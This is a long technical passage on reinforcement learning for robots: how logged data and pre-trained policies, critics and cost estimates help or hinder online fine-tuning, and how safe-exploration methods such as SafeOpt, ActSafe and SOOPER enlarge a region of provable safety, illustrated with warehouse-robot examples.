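A simpler way to express the saving is to ask how many online episodes a log is worth. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, show that N_off logged episodes count as about N_off / C online ones, where C is their own version of the concentrability coefficient. The final policy's shortfall from the best is then proportional to

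1 / √(N_off / C + N_on)

With 9,000 logged deliveries, a C of 3 and 1,000 real deliveries, the robot learns as much as it would from 4,000 real deliveries without a log, and the bound on its shortfall is half what it would be with the 1,000 real deliveries alone. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

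The same formula applies to average regret, but with a different C. For the final policy, the log has to cover what the best policy does, but for regret it has to cover what the worse policies do. An agent that doesn't know whether its log comes from the best policy has to try the alternatives that the log doesn't cover, and it loses reward each time it tries a worse one. A log of flawless driving may therefore not reduce regret at all. Huang and colleagues observed this in small random problems with 5 states and 10 actions. An agent whose log came from the best policy had slightly higher regret than an agent with no log, because it spent more of its time on actions missing from the log, nearly all of which were worse.

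An operator who knew that the log came from the best policy would copy it and have no regret. The result applies instead to a robot that keeps looking for improvements. If its demonstrators never made a mistake, the robot has to discover for itself which actions are mistakes. A log in which older robots scraped a shelf or skidded on a wet floor could leave it fewer to discover.

### Reaching the frontier sooner

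The bounds for learning from scratch assume an algorithm that explores efficiently. Many robots explore more crudely, for example by occasionally taking a random action, and a pre-trained policy can help them much more. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method described earlier, in which a guide policy starts each episode and a learning policy takes over, and gives a theoretical reason why it should help.

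Suppose a robot must follow a route with 20 junctions, each with two exits, only one of which is right. It earns a reward only if it gets all 20 right. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from. This is a version of the combination lock, a standard example in which the number of episodes that simple exploration needs grows exponentially with H, which is 20 here.

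Suppose the robot now has a guide that picks the right exit 97% of the time. The guide reaches the last junction on 56% of attempts. The robot lets the guide drive that far and chooses at random only at the last junction, so it soon learns which exit is right. The robot then takes over one junction earlier, and so on back to the start. Learning the whole route this way takes about 54 attempts on average.

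Uchendu and colleagues prove the general version. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the guide does. A simplified form of their method then needs on the order of C²H⁵SA²/ε² episodes, which grows polynomially with H instead of exponentially. A finite C is a weaker requirement than a finite C*, because the guide only has to reach the states the best policy visits and may choose the wrong actions there.

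The exponential gap is between crude exploration with a guide and crude exploration without one. As Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge, optimistic algorithms avoid exponential growth even from scratch. But those algorithms need reliable uncertainty estimates, which are hard to get from networks that process camera images. In a simulated grasping task that used such images, the jump-start method reached 91% success with 20 demonstrations, while the best other method given the same demonstrations reached 33%. With 20,000 demonstrations, all the methods reached 92% to 95%, presumably because so many examples left little to explore.

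A bad guide can be worse than no guide. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide trained to stand still in a maze, which would hinder the robot more than random exploration would. They also warn that a poor guide could lead to harm in fields such as robotics. A competent guide can also create risk. On the route with 20 junctions, a robot that chooses at random reaches the last one about once in 500,000 attempts, whereas the guided robot reaches it on more than half of its attempts from the first day. If the last junction is the dangerous one, the guide removes almost all of the delay before the robot first faces it.

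### Data from a different environment

In all these results, the log comes from the environment where the robot will work. Data from a simulator or another warehouse comes from an environment that differs from this one in ways nobody has fully measured. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) study how much learning such data can save.

Suppose first that the learner knows only that, for every state and action, the probability of any outcome differs by at most α between the simulator and the real environment. In the worst case, it then needs on the order of H³SA/ε² samples from the real environment, the same as when learning from scratch. This holds for any α of at least 48ε/H². With H = 20 steps and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 0.0012, so even a simulator whose probabilities are all correct to within 0.12 percentage points may reduce the number of real samples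 needed by no more than a constant factor.

Qu and colleagues note that data from such a close match already yield a good initial policy. The theorem concerns improving that policy to within ε of the best, so it is no obstacle if the owner is content with the initial policy. This improvement is hard because small errors in the probabilities can add up over an episode and change which action is best, and only real data can reveal them.

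The result changes if the learner knows how large any difference must be. Qu and colleagues assume that each state-action pair either behaves identically in both environments or differs by at least β. Their method first collects real data on every pair until its estimates are accurate to within β/4. It then marks as shifted every pair that appears to differ by more than β/2, and learns only those pairs afresh. For all the others it relies on the old data, which must be plentiful. The number of real samples is of the order of

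H³|B| / ε² + H²S²A / (pβ)²

where |B| is the number of shifted pairs and p is a probability with which the robot can reach any pair if it tries. The second term is the cost of finding out what has changed. When that cost would be too high, the method ignores the old data and learns from scratch.

In an example with 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, suppose 50 of the 500 state-action pairs are shifted, ε is 0.01, β is 0.5 and p is 0.1. Ignoring constants, learning from scratch takes 40 billion samples and this method takes 12 billion. Finding the shifted pairs takes two thirds of the 12 billion, so the saving is 3.3-fold rather than the tenfold one might expect. The search takes the same number of samples whatever the value of ε, so the method helps most when the owner wants a nearly perfect policy.

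Qu and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with 16 cells. The real version contained three traps that the old version lacked. Once in a trap, the agent could not leave until the episode ended. The method found the best policy after about a million samples, faster than a strong algorithm that did not use the old data. The method still did better than that algorithm when the researchers set β too high.

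The method assumes that the agent can start again after falling into a trap. To find out which state-action pairs have shifted, the agent must try every action in every state many times, including those that lead into a trap. In the grid world, an agent that falls into a trap loses only the rest of the episode. The simulated Mars rover, had it been real, could not have started another episode after falling into its crater. Similarly, a robot trained on a dry floor would find the oil in the aisle by braking on it.

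Coverage is also a less reliable measure of a log's usefulness when the environment changes. *Policy Finetuning* and *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* both rate a log by how well it covers the best policy. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives a counterexample in which such coverage is not enough. The best policy in the old environment can be very different from the best policy in the new one, so a log that covers the old policy perfectly may contain nothing useful about the new policy.

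### Lost reward and accidents

None of these theorems limits the number of accidents. Because each step earns between 0 and 1, an episode can lose at most H, so a robot that injures someone in the first second loses no more than one that stands still throughout. The designers could add a heavy penalty for injuries, but that would widen the range of rewards, and the regret bound would grow in proportion. Regret is also measured against the policy with the highest reward, so if overtaking before a blind corner saves enough time, a robot with zero regret does it on every trip.

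Pre-training can therefore greatly reduce how much a robot has to learn while reducing accidents much less. Suppose, in the example with 500 pairs, that a robot must try each pair 100 times to learn it, and that the log makes this unnecessary for the 450 covered pairs. The older robots kept to the safer places, so a trial of a covered pair causes an accident 0.1% of the time, compared with 2% for an uncovered pair.

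| | Accidents per trial | Trials from scratch | Trials after pre-training | Accidents from scratch | Accidents after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 covered pairs | 0.1% | 45,000 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 50 uncovered pairs | 2% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| All pairs | | 50,000 | 5,000 | 145 | 100 |

Pre-training reduces trials by 90% but accidents by only 31%. If covered and uncovered pairs were equally dangerous, accidents would also fall by 90%.

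The pre-trained robot also has accidents at a higher rate. It has about 20 in its first 1,000 trials, while the untrained robot has about 3 if it spreads its trials evenly over all the pairs. By then the pre-trained robot has done a fifth of its learning and the untrained robot a fiftieth.

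## When pre-training beats a fresh start in practice

According to the regret bounds, a log with good coverage leaves a robot much less to learn online. In practice, the robot may also keep its pre-trained policy, its critic and, if there is a safety limit, its cost estimates. Any of these can hinder learning. On one simulated task, an agent that kept all its pre-trained networks learned more slowly than one that started from scratch.

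### Safety estimates

In the BallCircle task, a ball earns reward for rolling fast along a circle and incurs cost when it leaves a marked strip. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, trained a policy for this task offline under a cost limit of 20 per episode. They then fine-tuned the policy and its critics directly, using a version of SAC for safety limits, and compared the result with the same algorithm trained from scratch. Each policy update used three new episodes. After 100 updates, the fine-tuned agent earned 54.7, a third of what it had earned before fine-tuning, while the agent trained from scratch earned 170.8. After 500 updates, the fine-tuned agent earned 176.6 and the agent trained from scratch earned 241.7.

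At 100 updates, however, the agent trained from scratch had a cost of 88.9, more than four times the limit, while the fine-tuned agent had a cost of zero. Judged only on safety, the fine-tuned agent was ahead at that point, but its caution did not come from having learned where the danger was.

The critics are part of the explanation. The safety critic was trained on a log in which most actions had zero cost, so it estimated a cost close to zero for familiar actions. Offline training had also raised its estimates for actions missing from the log, to keep the policy away from them. An agent with such a critic has little reason to leave the logged region, even if it could get more reward outside it and stay within the cost limit. In the warehouse, the critic would rate the blind corner as safe and the wide, dry corridor as dangerous, because only the blind corner is in the log.

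The other part is the weight on cost. Algorithms of this kind maximise

J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

where J_r and J_c are the expected reward and cost, d is the safety budget and λ is the weight. They raise λ while the cost is above the budget and lower it while the cost is below, usually in small steps proportional to the difference. Offline training does not supply a suitable starting value. On BallCircle, one offline method ended with λ at about 1,500, whereas fine-tuning needed about 0.65. Suppose each update changes λ by 0.001 times the difference between cost and budget. Even a policy with zero cost would then need about 75,000 updates to bring λ down from 1,500 to 0.65. If λ starts at zero instead and the cost stays at 50, λ takes 22 updates to reach 0.65, and the agent spends 66 episodes far over the limit.

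Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, has a repair for each problem. Before fine-tuning, it trains both critics further on the same log, with the policy held fixed and without the offline penalty, so that they estimate what this policy would really earn and cost. It also adds a bonus to the estimates where the policy is undecided between actions. During fine-tuning, a controller sets the weight:

λ = K₁ · excess cost + K₂ · accumulated excess + K₃ · recent rise in cost

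The usual update uses only the middle term. With K₁ at 0.02, a cost of 50 adds 0.6 to λ almost immediately. The controller also increases K₁ and K₂ while the average cost is above the limit and reduces them while the average is below it.

With both repairs, the agent earned a reward of 580.3 after 100 updates, at a cost of 19.2. Retraining the critics without adding the controller left the agent over the cost limit for much longer. Using the controller without retraining the critics achieved little. The directly fine-tuned agent already had the controller, so errors in the critics were enough to hold it back. Errors in the reward critic seem to have mattered more. Without the bonus, the final reward was 511.3 with both critics retrained, 364.7 with only the reward critic retrained, and 64.1 with only the safety critic retrained.

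The retrained safety critic is less reliable for situations that may lie outside the log. Chen and colleagues measured how well each critic's ranking of situations matched the returns and costs that followed, on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For situations from the BallCircle log, retraining raised the safety critic's score from 0.17 to 0.83. For random starting points, which may lie outside the log, it rose from −0.25 to only 0.36, and in another task, CarRun, to only 0.13. A robot at the foot of the ramp could hardly rely on such a ranking. The retrained critics also tended to overrate unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues regard this as useful because it encourages exploration, but they acknowledge that the cost, which a real robot would incur in operation, may jump at the start of fine-tuning before the controller brings it down.

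Results from three of the tasks show how much the comparison with training from scratch varies. Each entry gives reward / cost, averaged over five runs, and the cost limit is always 20.

| Task and number of updates | Before fine-tuning | Direct fine-tuning | From scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, 100 | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 170.8 / 88.9 | 580.3 / 19.2 |
| BallCircle, 500 | | 176.6 / 18.5 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
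| CarCircle, 100 | 265.0 / 14.0 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 49.1 / 16.4 | 330.6 / 18.8 |
| CarCircle, 500 | | 141.6 / 24.1 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah, 800 | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1,695.9 / 180.5 | 39.3 / 0.0 | 1,343.6 / 19.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 4,000 | | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1,074.3 / 28.8 | 1,544.8 / 20.0 |

In HalfCheetah, the pre-trained policy had kept within the cost limit, but direct fine-tuning raised its cost to nine times the limit. The agent trained from scratch had no cost at that stage, presumably because it had hardly learned to run. At the early check, direct fine-tuning was above the limit on four of the six tasks in the main comparison, and training from scratch was above it on three. These are single readings, so they do not show which agent had more violations in total. They do show that a policy can start within the limit and exceed it during fine-tuning. Marvel also exceeded the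 limit on CarRun when Chen and colleagues used a different offline method. Its cost was 60.0 after 100 updates and fell below the limit only later.

### The critic

Marvel starts by repairing the pre-trained critics. When Chen and colleagues instead trained new critics on the logged data, the BallCircle agent ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0. Two 2026 studies of tasks with a reward but no safety limit come close to the opposite conclusion.

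*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* compared two agents on each of six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a block, placing a can in a bin and solving a button puzzle. Both agents started with the same imitation policy and kept the same demonstrations, but one had a critic trained on those demonstrations and the other had a critic with random parameters. The pre-trained critic gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped at first, the advantage disappeared as fine-tuning went on. The result held when the agents made 20 critic updates per step instead of one.

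The study's explanation is that the pre-trained critic estimates values for the old policy, while fine-tuning needs values for a better one. An action's value depends on the policy that the robot follows afterwards. Suppose the warehouse has a narrow side aisle, which the old policy takes 90 seconds to drive through and a better policy could drive through in 40. A perfect critic for the old policy values the side aisle at −90 and ranks it below the main aisle at −60. The better policy needs a critic that values the side aisle at −40, but the logs of slow driving don't include that value. The mismatch remained even when the imitation policy succeeded nearly every time, although the old and new critics then agreed on many actions. Three ways of improving the policy offline, so that the critic would learn the values of a better policy, did not help.

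More varied experience did help. The study trained several extra policies on the same demonstrations and let each one act in the environment before fine-tuning. Because the policies made slightly different choices, the critic could compare actions that a single policy would never have tried. On average, this raised performance to 1.26 times that of ordinary critic pre-training. However, the extra attempts take place in the real environment, and some fail. The study's settings list 200 attempts at fitting a nut over a square peg, 30% of which failed.

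Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, leave the critic out of pre-training. They train the policy by imitation, create a new critic, and briefly train both on the log before going online. Usually 10,000 updates are enough, which take about 30 seconds on one graphics processor and no time on the robot. They compared this with the usual approach on 28 simulated tasks, using four algorithms, and the new critic did as well or better on most tasks. Final success on one three-cube task rose from 30.8% to 98.4%, but with a different algorithm, final success on a four-cube task fell from 89.6% to 71.6%.

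Their explanation is that the old critic is too pessimistic. Many of the logs consist mostly of failed or aimless attempts, and bootstrapping passes those low returns back until the critic undervalues nearly everything. Consistent with this, dropping the old critic made little difference on three tasks whose logs contain only successful demonstrations. That result also agrees with the other study, which used versions of the same three tasks.

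A policy's final success rate doesn't show how often it failed during fine-tuning, which matters on a real robot. On one task with a drawer, a window and other objects, the conventionally pre-trained policy succeeded every time before fine-tuning began, while the critic-free policy succeeded 16.4% of the time. Both ended at 100%. If the critic-free policy learned nothing during its first 100 attempts, about 84 of them would fail. The old critic had apparently improved the policy offline, even if it was of little use afterwards.

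One likely reason new critics failed so badly in BallCircle is that the version of SAC in Marvel lets the policy follow the critic without constraint. Both 2026 studies constrain the policy, which limits the damage a poor critic can do. In the first, the learned part of the policy can change each action only slightly. In the second, an imitation term pulls the policy towards the logged behaviour. Neither study trained a safety critic, so their results are no argument for discarding one. A random safety critic has no information about the blind corner or the ramp, and can learn about them only from a log that records costs or from new accidents and near misses.

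### The old data

In the peg-insertion work described earlier, Zhou and colleagues kept the policy and the critic but replaced the log with fresh experience from a warm-up on the robot. The critic-free method made the opposite choice, and its warm-up needs no real experience but relies on the log being informative.

Whether it is better to keep the pre-trained policy or start afresh with the log depends on the task. In a study of 63 combinations of task, data and pre-training method, Li and colleagues compared Zhou and colleagues' method, which keeps the policy and drops the log, with RLPD, which starts from random parameters and draws half of each training batch from the log. Zhou and colleagues' method worked far better on a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, but RLPD worked far better on a task in which a simulated hand moves a ball to a target.

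To explain this, they split the best return that fine-tuning reaches into three parts:

best return = offline return + (lowest return − offline return) + (best return − lowest return)

The offline return is the pre-trained policy's return or the average return in the log, whichever is higher. Final performance equals the offline return, minus the initial drop, plus the later gain. If the offline return is 60 and performance falls to 20 before climbing to 90, the sum is 60 − 40 + 70 = 90. This equation is true by arithmetic and can't be used by itself to predict performance, but it separates the loss of old ability from the gain of new ability. Measures that limit the loss often limit the gain too, so Li and colleagues recommend protecting only the better of the two sources, the policy or the log, which gives three regimes.

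| Regime | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clearly better than the data | Methods that stay close to the policy win | 24 of 32 |
| About equal | No clear difference | 2 of 8 |
| Data clearly better than the policy | Methods that keep replaying the data win | 19 of 23 |

Suppose the warehouse robots' logged trips took 60 seconds on average. The rule is to protect the pre-trained policy, for instance with a warm-up, if it takes 50 seconds, and to keep training on the log if it takes 80.

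The rule was right in 45 of the 63 cases, or 71%, and picked the wrong side in only three. Always choosing the policy would have been right in 27. The rule did badly in the middle regime, but the differences there were small, and details such as the algorithm's settings can easily change the result of a close comparison.

In the third regime, agents that kept the logged data but reset all their parameters to random values did better in 13 of the 23 cases than agents that kept both the data and their pre-trained parameters. Pre-training had left those networks with little useful knowledge and made them slower to learn. The reset agents still had the logged data, so they were not learning entirely from scratch. Resetting also has a drawback that a simulation does not show. The warehouse robot no longer knows how to drive and has to relearn this among the shelves.

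To apply the rule, an operator has to know how well the policy performs, and the log gives only the average return of the data. When Li and colleagues used the critic's values instead, accuracy dropped to 51%, and the rule picked the wrong side in 30% of cases. So the operator has to measure the policy's performance by running it in the real world. A warm-up with the frozen policy does this anyway, before the operator has to decide whether to keep the log. The rule also depends only on return, so it favours the log even if the log earned more because its drivers overtook before blind corners.

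### The policy

Large robot models usually learn from demonstrations without rewards, so the policy is often the only pre-trained network available for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then makes successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely, but it cannot reinforce an action the robot never tries.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary imitation can prevent a policy from improving through fine-tuning. Suppose demonstrators came to a junction n times and took action a n_a times. Imitation gives that action a probability of n_a / n. If the demonstrators would sometimes have turned left but never did in the recordings, imitation gives turning left a probability of zero. The robot then never turns left, so it cannot learn from further trips where turning left leads. The paper proves that on some tasks with too few demonstrations,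 this happens at least half the time, and that fine-tuning on the policy's own experience then cannot reach a near-optimal policy.

A simple remedy is to take a random action now and then. But random actions also spoil situations in which the demonstrations leave no doubt about what to do. To perform as well as plain imitation, the robot would have to take them so rarely that useful ones hardly ever came up. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead average over all the habits the demonstrators might have had, given the recordings. If every habit is equally likely beforehand and there are A possible actions, the probability becomes

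(n_a + 1) / (n + A)

With four possible actions and six recorded visits, an action that nobody took gets a probability of 1/10. After 996 visits it gets 1/1,000, because its absence is then stronger evidence that demonstrators rarely take it. Mixing a little of this distribution into the imitation policy leaves the guarantee on initial performance unchanged, apart from constants. The robot then takes the demonstrators' rarer actions at no less than about 1/(A + H) of their rate, where A is the number of possible actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. For 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about 1/110 of the demonstrators' rate. No method with the same initial guarantee can ensure much more than 1/A of their rate.

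A robot arm's movements are continuous, so they can't be counted. For this case, the method trains an ensemble of networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measures how much the networks disagree in each situation. It then adds noise of that size to the recorded actions and trains the policy on the result.

The simulation experiments covered 16 kitchen tasks. The robot ran its policy 2,000 times on a task and trained a critic on the successes and failures. It then sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the highest value. This raised the ordinary policy's success rate from 22.2% to 36.3% and the broader policy's from 23.5% to 63.4%. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere gave 47.6%, so it matters where the noise goes.

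They also tried it on a real WidowX arm, with 10 demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot and 100 practice attempts per task. On the corn task, the ordinary policy improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the broader one from 7 to 13. On picking up a banana, which was not in the demonstrations, they improved from 2 to 10 and from 4 to 16. With 20 trials each, the exact differences are uncertain, but their direction matches the simulations.

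The method adds the most noise where demonstrations are scarce, which is also where there is the least evidence about what is safe. The formula gives an unrecorded shortcut and an unrecorded drop off a kerb the same probability. An experiment on a simulated lifting task suggests a partial solution. Success reached 82.7% when the ordinary policy collected all the practice data and the robot later chose among the broader policy's actions. Using the broader policy for both stages gave 81.3%, and using the ordinary policy for both gave 68.1%. If this holds elsewhere, the robot may not need the broader policy during practice, but it would still end up relying on a critic's estimates to take actions it had rarely or never practised.

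Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, begin with a varied policy too, and then narrow it down. They stop imitation training early so that the policy keeps proposing different ways of doing a task. They then freeze it and train a small network that adjusts its proposals:

action = frozen policy's proposal + learned correction

Training favours corrections that the critic values highly, but penalises each one in proportion to the square of its size. It lifts the penalty only if the critic gives the corrected action a higher value than the original, and that value is slightly below the return the robot has achieved from the same point. The second condition guards against overestimates that can make the policy progressively worse. At each decision, the robot generates several corrected actions and carries out the one with the highest value.

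Sun and Song report success on long manipulation tasks from camera images, in simulation and in a belt assembly task on a real robot. They also found that removing the demonstrations from the online training data made little difference to final performance, presumably because the frozen policy preserves what it learned from them. The corrections stay close to familiar actions but can still take the robot to unfamiliar places. If a correction makes the warehouse robot drift sideways at 0.05 metres per second for 20 seconds, it ends up a metre off its usual line.

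The largest gains on a real arm come from *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a vision-language-action model and trains both the model and a conservative critic on demonstrations. The robot then collects some experience of its own, and this conservative training continues on the old and new data combined. Zhou and colleagues' warm-up instead replaces the old data.

During online fine-tuning, the policy proposes several actions for each situation the robot has been in, and the critic scores them. If their average score is higher than the score of the action the robot took, the policy learns to imitate the above-average proposals, with more weight on the best. Otherwise, it learns to imitate the action the robot took. If the critic is accurate, the policy therefore always learns from actions at least as good as its average proposal. If the critic overrates driving up the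 ramp, the policy learns to drive up the ramp.

On a Franka arm, Zhang and colleagues tested six tasks, including opening a drawer, inserting a USB plug and stacking cubes. Plain imitation succeeded 45.0% of the time. The prepared policy succeeded 48.3% of the time before online fine-tuning and 98.3% after it, and the average attempt fell from 115 steps to 39. Nobody stepped in to correct the robot, whereas people do in many other methods for real arms. On the USB task, the preparation initially lowered the success rate from 75% with imitation to 60%, and online training then raised it to 100%.

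In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested the method with and without the warm-up on four tasks. The full method took 4,000 to 20,000 steps to reach 80% success. Without the warm-up, it took 8,000 to 30,000 steps, and performance dropped as soon as online training began. On average, the warm-up saved about a third of the steps.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the warm-up also keeps exploration safe on hardware, but they don't test this. On the real arm, they measured success and speed but not collisions, excessive force or damage. Neither they nor Wagenmaker and colleagues ran an untrained policy for comparison. It would probably have done very badly, because a robot earns a reward in these tasks only when it succeeds, and a random arm almost never inserts a USB plug. There is therefore a strong case that carrying over the policy helps the robot learn the task at all, but how many accidents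 it has while learning, compared with an untrained arm, remains unmeasured.

| Carried over | What helped | What misled | Compared with scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety estimates | Retraining both critics on the log, and a cost weight that reacts quickly | Costs near zero for familiar actions and inflated for unfamiliar ones; a cost weight more than 2,000 times too large | On BallCircle, direct fine-tuning earned less than scratch, and Marvel earned 2.5 times as much as scratch after 500 updates |
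| Critic | Experience from several policies, or a new critic with a short warm-up | Values that describe the old policy, or that failed attempts in the log have dragged down | With the same pre-trained policy, a random critic did about as well on six tasks, but new critics failed on BallCircle |
| Old data | Replaying the log when it is better than the policy | A log that is worse than the policy | With strong data, random networks that kept the log beat pre-trained ones in 13 of 23 cases; none of these started without data |
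| Policy | Some probability for actions missing from the demonstrations, a warm-up, and small corrections to a frozen policy | Zero probability for useful actions | FORCE raised success from 48.3% to 98.3% on a real arm, with no untrained arm for comparison |

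## Enlarging the safe region with a guarantee

None of the fine-tuning methods above can guarantee in advance that a robot will stay within its safety budget while it learns. Other methods start from a region where there is evidence of safety and enlarge it step by step, with a proof before each step that the robot will stay within the budget. Each proof depends on assumptions about what lies just outside the region.

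### Expansion from smoothness

The simplest assumption is the one behind Turchetta and colleagues' certificates, that conditions change gradually. Let the risk at a spot be the share of their motion that the wheels lose to slipping, which the robot can measure by driving there slowly. At the edge of the known safe region the risk is 0.1, the limit is 0.5, and the engineers assume that risk rises by at most 2 per metre. The robot may then advance by

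(limit − measured risk) / steepest rise = (0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.2 metres

because even in the worst case the risk only just reaches 0.5 there. It drives those 0.2 metres and measures again. If the risk is now 0.2, it may go another 0.15 metres. If the risk is still 0.1, it may go another 0.2 metres, and if it is 0.5, expansion in this direction is over. Measurement errors shorten the steps. If a reading of 0.1 may be off by 0.04, the robot has to assume 0.14 and may advance only 0.18 metres.

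Suppose the risk actually rises by 4 per metre. It then reaches 0.9 after the first 0.2 metres, far above the limit, and the engineers couldn't have predicted this from the reading at the edge. They could assume a much steeper rise for safety, but at 20 per metre each step shrinks to 2 centimetres. A 10-metre ramp with a constant risk of 0.1 would take 500 measurements instead of 50. Even with a good assumption, the robot can't cross a strip where the risk exceeds the limit to reach dry floor beyond it.

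### From safe Bayesian optimisation to ActSafe

Researchers first used this kind of expansion to tune settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems where the result of every trial must stay above a safety threshold. One of its examples is medical treatment that must never cause a patient discomfort. The approach is called safe Bayesian optimisation because a statistical model of the results so far guides the choice of the next trial.

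Suppose engineers want to tune the warehouse robot's top speed and braking strength. They need a few combinations that they already know to be safe, and a limit on how steeply the results can change between similar combinations. SafeOpt, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes it, fits a Gaussian process to the results and repeats three steps:

1. Add to the safe set every combination that the slope limit certifies from a combination already in it.
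2. Within the safe set, find the combinations that might be the best, and the "expanders", whose trial might certify new combinations.
3. Try the most uncertain of these and update the model.

The search tries expanders because the best combination may lie outside the initial safe set, and trying only promising combinations may never reach it. But expanders can also waste trials. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in all directions, including those already known to be worse, and proposes a method that expands only where the best combination might be.

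*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to tuning a drone's controller. It dropped the slope limit and used only the Gaussian process to judge which settings were very likely to be safe, so that judgment depends on the assumed correlations between settings. A robot exploring a physical space also has to travel to each spot it wants to measure. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) therefore restricts expansion to places the robot can reach and return from, and proves that exploration finishes in finite time.

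Methods that keep an explicit set of safe settings work for controllers with a few parameters, but a neural network has far too many. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, instead learn a model of the environment and define the safe set through it. They start from a few policies that are known to be safe, for instance from a simulator or demonstrations. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

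P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any model that fits the data, and D(π, π′) limits how much the difference between the two policies' actions could add to it. As before, d is the safety budget.

The distance D shows how conservative such a proof has to be. It grows with the square of the number of steps, because a small change in an early action can alter everything after it. For example, an episode might have 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, smoothness constants of 1, random noise of 0.1 in each state and 10 units of unused budget. The two policies' actions may then differ by only about 0.0001 on average. If the actions are speeds in metres per second, that is a tenth of a millimetre per second. As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to evaluate for continuous actions and use it mainly as a guide. The guidance is to reduce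 the uncertainty about policies already in the safe set, which lowers P and lets new policies in.

ActSafe does this in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs whichever safe policy visits the most uncertain situations. It then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one that expansion can reach from the starting set. The number of episodes required grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

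To apply the method to large problems such as control from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. They report significantly fewer violations than with other methods, but this is weaker than the theorem's guarantee. A warehouse owner would also object to the first stage, because the robot may deliver hardly any bins during it.

### How SOOPER works

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate exploration stage. Its algorithm, SOOPER, is designed for cases like the warehouse robot, which already has a cautious pre-trained policy. SOOPER uses that policy as the fallback and trains a second policy to outperform it.

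SOOPER keeps a set of plausible models of the environment. Each prediction of the next state has a best estimate and a margin of error, and a model is plausible if its predictions stay within that margin everywhere. Before the first real trip, the set comes from logged data or from a simulator with a stated maximum error. If the simulator predicts that the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, give or take 0.2, the plausible stopping distances from 2 metres per second are 1.7 to 2.5 metres, a range that narrows with data from real trips.

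**The pessimistic cost of the fallback.** For every state and action, SOOPER estimates what it would cost to take the action and then let the fallback policy drive, if the worst plausible model were the true one. Searching through all the models for the worst is intractable. SOOPER therefore uses the best-estimate model and charges extra for uncertainty:

Q_pess(s, a) = E[sum of γᵗ · (cost + λ · uncertainty of the model)]

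With a large enough λ, this estimate is provably at least as high as the worst case. But the formula in the proof gives a very large λ. It is 5,940 with γ = 0.99, four state variables, costs of at most 1, a margin of two standard deviations and noise of 0.1. An uncertainty of 0.0001 at every step would then add about 59 to the estimated cost, so a robot with a budget of 20 would never leave the fallback. In the experiments, λ is a tunable setting. On a task with a swinging pole, raising it kept the cost within the limit more consistently but reduced performance.

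**The switching rule.** Before each step, the learning policy proposes an action a. The robot carries it out only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q_pess(s, a) < d

and otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. Leaving the discount aside, suppose the budget is 10 and the trip has cost 3 so far. If the proposed action has a pessimistic future cost of 5, the total is 8 and the robot goes ahead. If the trip has later cost 4 and the next proposal has a pessimistic future cost of 7, the total is 11 and the fallback takes over. The learning policy can therefore go to places that the fallback would avoid, as long as the fallback could still finish the trip within the budget.

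**Planning in the model.** Between trips, the learning policy practises in the learned model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated trip ends as soon as the switching rule would call the fallback, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would still earn. If the fallback would need another 60 seconds from the foot of the ramp, and a route over the ramp takes 20 seconds without triggering the rule, the policy learns to prefer the ramp. The policy also earns a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. This bonus is the optimistic part of the method and replaces ActSafe's separate stage. Data from those visits reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the pessimistic cost and lets the learning policy keep control for longer on the next trip.

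### The safety theorem

By the theorem, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof starts with the fallback able to complete the trip within the budget. If the robot then takes an action that passes the test, the fallback could still complete the trip from wherever the action leads, even under the worst plausible model. This also holds in the real environment, because it is one of the plausible models. At the next step, the robot either takes another action that passes the test or switches to the fallback.

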